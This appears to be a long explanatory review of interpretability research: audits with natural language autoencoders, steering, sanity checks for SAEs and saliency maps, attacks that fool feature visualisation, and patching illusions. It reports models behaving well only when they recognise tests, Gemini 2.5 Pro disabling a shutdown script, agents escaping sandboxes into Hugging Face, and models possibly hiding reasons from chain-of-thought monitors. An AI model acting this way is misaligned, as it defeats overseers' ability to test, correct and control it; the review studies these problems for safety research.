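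Rare events are a problem for any monitor. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe would be 99.9% accurate, but someone would still have to find a way to check the alarms.

### Auditing a model before release

In an audit, investigators have more time per transcript but often only a vague idea of what they are looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this situation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct h from that text alone, producing ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has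 to carry information about the activation, but it doesn't have to be true or readable. The team first trained both models on ordinary summaries, which kept the explanations readable.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the most convincing case. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. The training data are independent of the NLA, so they provide a good check on the hypothesis.

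Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so in writing. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation of any sampled token referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. In a control sample of 50 real coding sessions, it flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

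Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so the team tested whether they moved in the expected direction. They generally fell when the team made the prompts more realistic, though several differences were within the noise. The method also missed cases in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail an engineer, where it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's written text did. NLA explanations also make false claims about the text in front of the model at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. The team therefore gives more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur across several tokens, and uses other methods to confirm them.

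### Steering a model

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction v to its activations as it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can obtain v by subtracting the activations on a neutral prompt from those on a similar prompt that contains the concept. The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the concept.

Anthropic used interpretability in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

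The true rate may be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It may also be lower, because steering can disrupt a model in unrelated ways, and some of the misbehaviour might come from that. One useful control is to steer equally strongly in a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, although its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. They edited the NLA's explanation to describe a penalty, turned the change into a steering direction, and got more odd numbers than with a random direction. The model still always answered with a number, which suggests that the intervention was fairly specific.

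### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If researchers understood a model's mechanisms well enough, they could forecast its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Current results are more modest. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to forecast what a model will learn from preference data, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. They use SAE latents to find concepts that are significantly more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. When they applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, it helped them find that training on Dolci makes a model easier to jailbreak, that is, to get round its safeguards.

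The same information can change what the model learns. If r is the reward for a response and s measures how strongly the response expresses an unwanted concept, training can use

r′ = r − λs

so that the model gains less from expressing it. Bhalla and colleagues tested this and three related methods by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although deleting the offending tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole response.

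This forecasts only a tendency. It doesn't identify which jailbreaks will work or on which prompts, so it falls well short of predicting behaviour "on arbitrary inputs", the standard in Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding. A fair test of the SAE's contribution would also include a baseline that needs little compute, such as a language model that reads a sample of the pairs and lists the differences.

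### Learning science from a network

Researchers can learn how networks work, or they can learn about the world from a network that knows something they don't. There is more progress on how networks work. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder, as on a clock face. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as angles and relies on identities such as

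cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Researchers recognised the method only after taking the network apart.

A newer example concerns planning in verse. Opus 4.6 tends to follow a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "rabbit" in the NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted it back into a steering direction, and applied it at the line break. About half the time, the new line ended in a word that fitted the edit, though some completions were garbled. This supports the claim that the model plans its rhymes, but the failures show that the NLA captured only part of the plan.

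Knowledge about the world is harder to confirm. If a network that predicts protein structures contains an unfamiliar concept, the concept might reflect a new biological regularity or a quirk of the training data, and only experiments outside the network can show which. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's record with a list of innovations, including better image classifiers and vision models. The list is a good answer to the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful, but its entries are improvements to AI, not discoveries about the world outside it.

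### Giving regulators evidence

Outside investigators can use evidence from inside a model only if they have access to the model and someone knows how to interpret that evidence. Neither condition held in the most prominent recent case. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

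Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its researchers couldn't run it by then either. A word search can't prove that nobody examined the model's activations, but no evidence of such an examination reached the public.

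Transcripts can often establish what an agent did, but it is harder to establish why. The reason matters because a confused model may need clearer instructions, whereas one pursuing a harmful goal may need to be withdrawn. Evidence from inside the model might help establish the reason, if developers preserve the model and let someone independent repeat the analysis. Henry accepts that the available tools were also immature. Google DeepMind's team had written in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, and this incident involved all three.

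### Cost, simpler methods and other architectures

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Better tools can also require a lot of compute. An NLA needs one full copy of the model under study and part of another, and it generates up to about 500 tokens to explain each activation. Explaining 50 tokens sampled from a transcript can therefore take 25,000 tokens, and explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript could take 5 million, all for a single layer.

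A simpler method may answer the question, so it is worth trying one first. Nanda and colleagues studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the team started by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say clearly that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

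The conflict between the instructions clearly mattered, and the investigation needed no interpretability tools. But the method relies on a chain of thought that reflects the model's actual reasoning. It would be less convincing for a model that had learned to keep its real reasons out of it, which is what worries Lindsey.

Many tools also assume a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all the models discussed so far. A state space model, for example, replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. In a simple version, the summary after token t is

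sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

where xₜ is the new input, and A and B are matrices that the model learns. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can see that a head at the end of a sentence attends to "Mary". A pure state space model has no attention weights to read, so the researcher has to work out how the name survives in s. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. Descriptions of what a mechanism does may carry over better than the tools for finding it. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying, led to better state space models such as H3 and BASED.

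### Full understanding or measurable usefulness

The mixed record has sharpened a disagreement about what the field should aim for. The ambitious view is that researchers should keep working towards a complete account of how networks compute, because a partial one may omit the mechanism that matters. Goodfire, which holds a version of this view, wants to break models into meaningful parts and use them to predict what each piece of training data will teach, so that it can change what the model learns. In another argument for the ambitious view, a commenter on the DeepMind team's essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by predicting its practical effects, and worried that researchers who plan around near-term impact will miss the most important discoveries.

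Nanda and colleagues defend the "pragmatic" view that researchers should choose a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, then measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete problem that people can attempt on today's models. Their main argument comes from their experience with SAEs, which they worked on for much of 2024. They measured success largely by reconstruction and sparsity and improved those scores, but nobody could say how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. They learned much more when they tried SAEs on practical tasks. They still want part of the field to pursue ambitious work, but think researchers already favour it because it is intellectually satisfying.

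Proxy tasks can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the framework has no procedure for noticing when a proxy task has stopped tracking its goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise the danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, claiming that measurable scores inevitably crowd out understanding. It cites NLAs as a failure on both counts because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

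Anthropic's shift towards present-day safety work, which Lindsey described in December 2026, puts the company fairly close to the pragmatic view. Its team now favours work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. It differs from DeepMind mostly in method. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking final results but not very helpful for guiding research.

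The experience with SAEs is good evidence that researchers need tests outside their own metrics. Reconstruction scores could have kept improving for years without revealing that a linear probe was the better monitor. The same experience is much weaker evidence about whether a complete account of a network is possible. The pragmatic approach works best where researchers can collect examples of what they want to detect, and they can't do that for a mechanism nobody has seen.

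### Why safety claims need stronger evidence

How far "we found no deception mechanism" supports "there is none" depends on the search's sensitivity, meaning the probability that it would have found the mechanism if there were one. If p is the probability of a mechanism before the search and s is the sensitivity, then after a search that finds nothing (and assuming no false alarms)

probability of a mechanism = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

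If the prior probability p is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.6% when the search's sensitivity s is 95%, but only to about 5% when s is 50%. Nobody knows s for most interpretability methods, so it is unclear how much finding nothing should lower the probability.

After Claude models recently directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should make audits more sensitive to similar incidents, but they may do little to detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen.

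Sensitivity can also fall when there is something to find. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them, so its score of 0% was least informative about the situations that mattered most. More generally, a model or user with a reason to avoid detection may defeat a monitor that works well on ordinary cases. Researchers can estimate s by planting mechanisms and counting how many a method finds. But a method that finds 95% of planted mechanisms may find far fewer of those that arise in ordinary training, and fewer still of those designed to escape it.

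## Feature descriptions that look convincing but are wrong

Monitors, audits and steering experiments often depend on a claim that "this unit means X", where the unit is a neuron, an SAE latent or some other direction in the activations. The evidence is usually the inputs that activate the unit most. Researchers have tested such claims by switching to other inputs and by applying the same method where nothing had been learned. In the most severe tests, they built networks to mislead the method.

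### One neuron and four text collections

BERT, an early language model from Google, can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers in its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that gave one of these numbers, neuron 221, its highest values. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label that failed on the other two.

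The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random sample. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

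The 82% is probably the most damaging of these numbers. The randomly chosen directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, even though nobody expects a random direction to stand for a concept.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at its edge differ from those of other collections. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak German and Norway's northernmost towns are fishing ports, but "north" doesn't mean German-speaking or fishing. Some patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed a lot in how readily they found them.

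This result refutes the general label, but not the idea that directions can have stable meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often common words appeared at different activation levels. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four collections. A steady trend would appear by chance in one collection about 1.7% of the time, so if the collections were independent, the chance of one in all four would be less than one in ten million. These trends are real, but a reader would be unlikely to spot them in ten top sentences.

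A whole sentence also has many properties that could form an accidental pattern, so latents that respond to single tokens may be more stable. Checking a label on several collections of text takes little effort. Tigges and colleagues used newly written texts, which are a stricter test because they don't have to resemble any existing collection.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

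A description could hold up on every collection and still reflect the data rather than anything the network learned. The best-known null control for this problem comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most for a classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

map = ∂S/∂x

where S is the network's score for a class and x is the image. Guided backpropagation changes this calculation by setting negative gradients to zero as it works back through each ReLU, and the resulting pictures look cleaner.

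In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

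Randomising the network changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The map of a bird was convincing because the photograph contained the bird's outline. With two other methods, the bird was still visible after randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

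Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could have caused some of the failures. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may well respond to the digit too, so a map that highlights it is correct for both the trained and the random network. They therefore put a random shape next to the digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a different map for a random one. It also passed when each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

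So guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the model, and any judgment of a method has to specify the task. The reply doesn't change the result for ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, where the method's maps still carry little information about training. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

### Labels for random language models

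Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, they trained SAEs on the normal model, on the model before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

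A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, a language model read the label and texts with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to about chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, which fits earlier work by Anthropic in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

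Some labels for the random models were wrong. One latent in a fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Other labels may be accurate, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W then gives

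Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for "Stark". Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLPs preserve this kind of structure or even add to it. This is a good defence of SAEs, but an accurate label of this kind is not evidence of learning.

Training does leave a mark that the average label score misses. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

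H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. H rose from layer to layer in trained models and was generally lower in random ones. The trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, as one would expect of abstract concepts. The null control therefore shows that high label scores are not enough to establish that we found what the model learned, but it does not show how many of a trained model's labels are right.

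### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the SAE partly random instead. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a looser version, the decoder's directions could learn but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

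| Score | Fully trained SAE | Headline baseline | Strictly fixed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 (random encoder) |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.63 |

The last column covers SAEs with 160 or more active latents per token. The headline comparison looks terrible for SAEs, but the closest baseline, the looser one, is not very random. At the limit, each of its directions has the form

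d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction that training prefers. The activations here have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A latent that can reach 0.6 with a direction chosen by training has learned a great deal.

The strict baselines are better null controls, and they did clearly worse than real SAEs on reconstruction and editing. For labels, the random encoder is the fairest comparison, because the encoder determines when a latent is active, and training can still adjust the encoder freely when the decoder is fixed. It is still worrying that about 30% of the latents with a random encoder had labels that scored above 0.7, and that real SAEs were barely better than the strict baselines at detecting concepts. The small gap in concept detection is probably due to chance matches in such a large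 dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. The test was demanding because there were 32 features for every dimension. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure is not inherent in SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs".

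### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

If a partly random SAE can score well, the scores need testing too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The label score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference means much. For detecting a concept from one latent, the threshold was 0.035. Between single runs, a gap of 0.03, like those in the table above, would therefore be convincing for labels but could be noise for concept detection.

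A score can also be repeatable but measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this by training 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and comparing their scores with their true quality. One evaluation, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false link, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester removes the latents for gender. An SAE with perfect features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the tester removed 500 latents, the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. A related evaluation had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting. Chanin recommends dropping both evaluations.

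The most reliable evaluation was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin couldn't check label scores against the truth in this way, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words. Label scores also failed to distinguish the differences between four similar SAE variants from training noise. So although the scores are stable from run to run, it is unclear how well they track SAE quality.

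Even a valid label score would measure only how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Tidy features don't guarantee a simple mechanism. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 small that used 26% fewer latents for the indirect-object task, but its circuit was no smaller at 85% faithfulness.

Better tests do exist where people have already annotated the concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained SAEs for image models with untrained ones and with random activations. One common score hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues then matched latents to human annotations, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and used an image generator to make pairs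 of pictures that differed in one attribute. If Δ is the average change in whether the matched latents are active, their score is

score = Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

If an image edit changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score for how reliably this happens was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, and much higher for trained SAEs. In one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits, so the match partly reflected coincidences in the data. Like probing, the method covers only concepts that someone has annotated.

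### Networks built to fool a visualisation

Nobody was trying to hide anything in the tests described so far, but in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered image networks to deceive feature visualisation. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Researchers take the final picture to show what the unit detects. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can change the network in any way that preserves its behaviour on natural images, but cannot change the visualisation method. A company hiding part of a model's behaviour from a regulator would be in roughly the same position as this attacker.

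The attack exploits the fact that these synthetic pictures look nothing like photographs. Suppose unit F detects feathers and unit D detects doughnuts. The attacker adds a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and connects the units like this, where k is a very large number:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore acts as a feather detector on every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

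Geirhos and colleagues used a classifier to manipulate the feature visualisations for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. A different attack, which needed no classifier, added units that are inactive on natural images and activate only at the extreme activations that visualisation produces. This gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

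These networks are contrived, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that such an attack may rarely be plausible, so they also checked an unaltered Inception-V1. For last-layer units, whose classes are known, they compared how the network processes a class's feature visualization with how it processes real photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. So the visualization for "cat" reveals little about how the network gets from a photograph to "cat". It could still correctly show what the unit detects, because this check compares only how the network processes the images.

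Geirhos and colleagues also proved when a visualisation can be trusted. They assumed an ideal one that reveals the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values, and worked out what this guarantees about every other input. Consider two possible units whose input is a single number between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x¹⁰

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.8, however, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.11. Someone who has seen only the visualisation can't predict whether the activation at that point will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

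The proof extends this to neural networks in general, and even to much simpler classes such as convex functions. In the worst case, no way of reading the visualisation predicts a unit's activation better than always guessing the midpoint of its range. Guarantees require already knowing a lot about the unit, for instance that it is a straight-line function of a single number. If the activation is known to change slowly enough as the input changes, the visualisation can at least show which end of the range the activation for a new input is closer to.

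This result concerns what visualisations can guarantee, and doesn't show that they are usually wrong for ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and consider visualisations unreliable for auditing a model someone else trained. Labels based on the texts that most activate a unit need the same caution, because they also describe the unit only near its maximum activation.

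## A patching test that passed for the wrong reason

The texts that most activate a unit show what it responds to, but not whether the network uses that information. To test this, researchers often patch part of an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, they usually conclude that this part normally carries the information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong when the patch covers only a single direction, because the patch can change the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Atticus Geiger, who had helped invent the search method that the paper criticises, joined as an author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

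### A network with three hidden values

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher takes the activation a from one input and a′ from another, and calculates

patched a = a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

This changes a along v and leaves it the same in every perpendicular direction.

The paper's toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x, and only the third value carries x to the output. The first value varies with the input, but changing it has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second value is dormant. It is 0 for every input, so copying it from one input to another does nothing, but setting it to any other value would change the output.

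Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input x′. The projections onto v are x/√2 and x′/√2, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two values:

hidden values = (x + (x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the third value gives (1, 0, 5), which also outputs 5. The outputs alone are equally good evidence for both directions, but the first patch puts a 2 in the second position, a value that no input produces there.

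The patch works because v combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The two inputs differ along the disconnected part, and the dormant part turns that difference into a change in the output. Copying only the first value gives (5, 0, 1), and copying only the second gives (1, 0, 1). The output is 1 in both cases, so neither part is enough alone.

Real networks have room for many such combinations. The hidden layer of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 numbers, and a matrix converts them into the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected. Researchers often choose v with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the predicted output, whether or not the network normally uses that direction.

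### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which Wang and colleagues had already found a circuit. The test targeted the signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass to the later name movers. Each patch went between two sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and was meant to make the model choose the wrong name.

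The team used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, which didn't seem to matter for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They tested both on a new template with new names, objects and places. Their main score is

logit difference removed = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) ÷ (logit difference before it)

A score above 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

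| Patch | Logit difference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference. But replacing the MLP's whole activation, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part of the direction. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the model uses that direction. The MLP result was similar with 100 dimensions instead of one. The score was 62%, and it dropped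 to 17% when the team patched the connected and disconnected parts separately.

### Facts and model editing

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in an MLP that would, for example, make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" when patched from a prompt about the Colosseum. They found directions that changed the answer, but again patching the connected part alone had very little effect, as did patching the whole MLP activation. The difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part of the direction and only about 0.4 with the connected part.

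This helps to explain a puzzle about model editing. A method called ROME changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of a column a and a row bᵀ, to an MLP's output matrix W. Earlier work had found that ROME can succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues proved that every one-direction patch in an MLP has an equivalent edit. If u is the activation at the patched token and u′ is the one from the other prompt, the patch adds (v·(u′ − u))Wv to the layer's output. Let a be this vector, and choose any b with b·u = 1. Then

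(W + abᵀ)u = Wu + a

which is exactly what the layer outputs after the patch. The edit applies to every token, whereas the patch applies to one, but this made almost no difference in the experiments.

Makelov and colleagues also found an approximate converse. In layers 20 to 35, a closely related intervention on one direction had nearly the same effect as ROME's own edits, and it stopped working without its disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact, because the edit may have created a new pathway. ROME can still be a good way to change facts, since that doesn't require the pathway to have existed before the edit.

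### Whether it is an illusion

Geiger also co-wrote the main published objection, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues reproduce the IOI result, in which patching changes about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. But they reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information.

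One of their arguments is that the test for illusions also rejects the direction that clearly carries x in the toy network. That direction splits into a disconnected part and a connected part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along the second, connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. However, this calculation leaves that part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). So with rescaling, the test doesn't reject the good direction, but it can't distinguish it from the bad one in this network.

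Their other point about the toy network is harder to answer. The hidden values can also be described by their projections onto (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), which contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this description, the network computes

y = x − x + x

and the patch changes the first x to x′. The direction carried the input all along, and another direction cancelled it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of coordinates in the toy network. They reply that real networks are divided into components with different functions, so some descriptions are more natural than others. Suppose the first two hidden values belonged to an MLP and the third to the residual stream. Replacing the whole MLP activation would give (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the MLP would contribute nothing overall.

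Two strong signals could still cancel inside the MLP. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in many layers, and their best evidence comes from a null control. They replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale and ran the search again. To keep the rest of the model working, they kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one it found with the trained weights. A random layer has not learned anything about names, so finding such a direction in the trained layer is very weak evidence that the trained layer has learned anything about them.

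*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that the cancellation reading does not support the original conclusion. Patching the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged, so on either reading the network does not normally produce the effect.

Wu and colleagues make stronger objections to the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a null result, since their own earlier work with DAS changed around 85%. They also point out that the logit score can be high even if no answer changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them may not be enough to change the answer. That is a good reason to use a graded score, but it also means the MLP direction passed only a fairly weak test.

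The directions in the factual experiment did change the answers, but each was fitted to one pair of facts and evaluated on the same pair, so the experiment didn't test whether they generalised. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may do nothing more than return the other prompt's answer. The IOI direction did generalise, but it rarely changed the answer. A direction that generalised, changed the answer and still failed the other checks would be a more convincing example.

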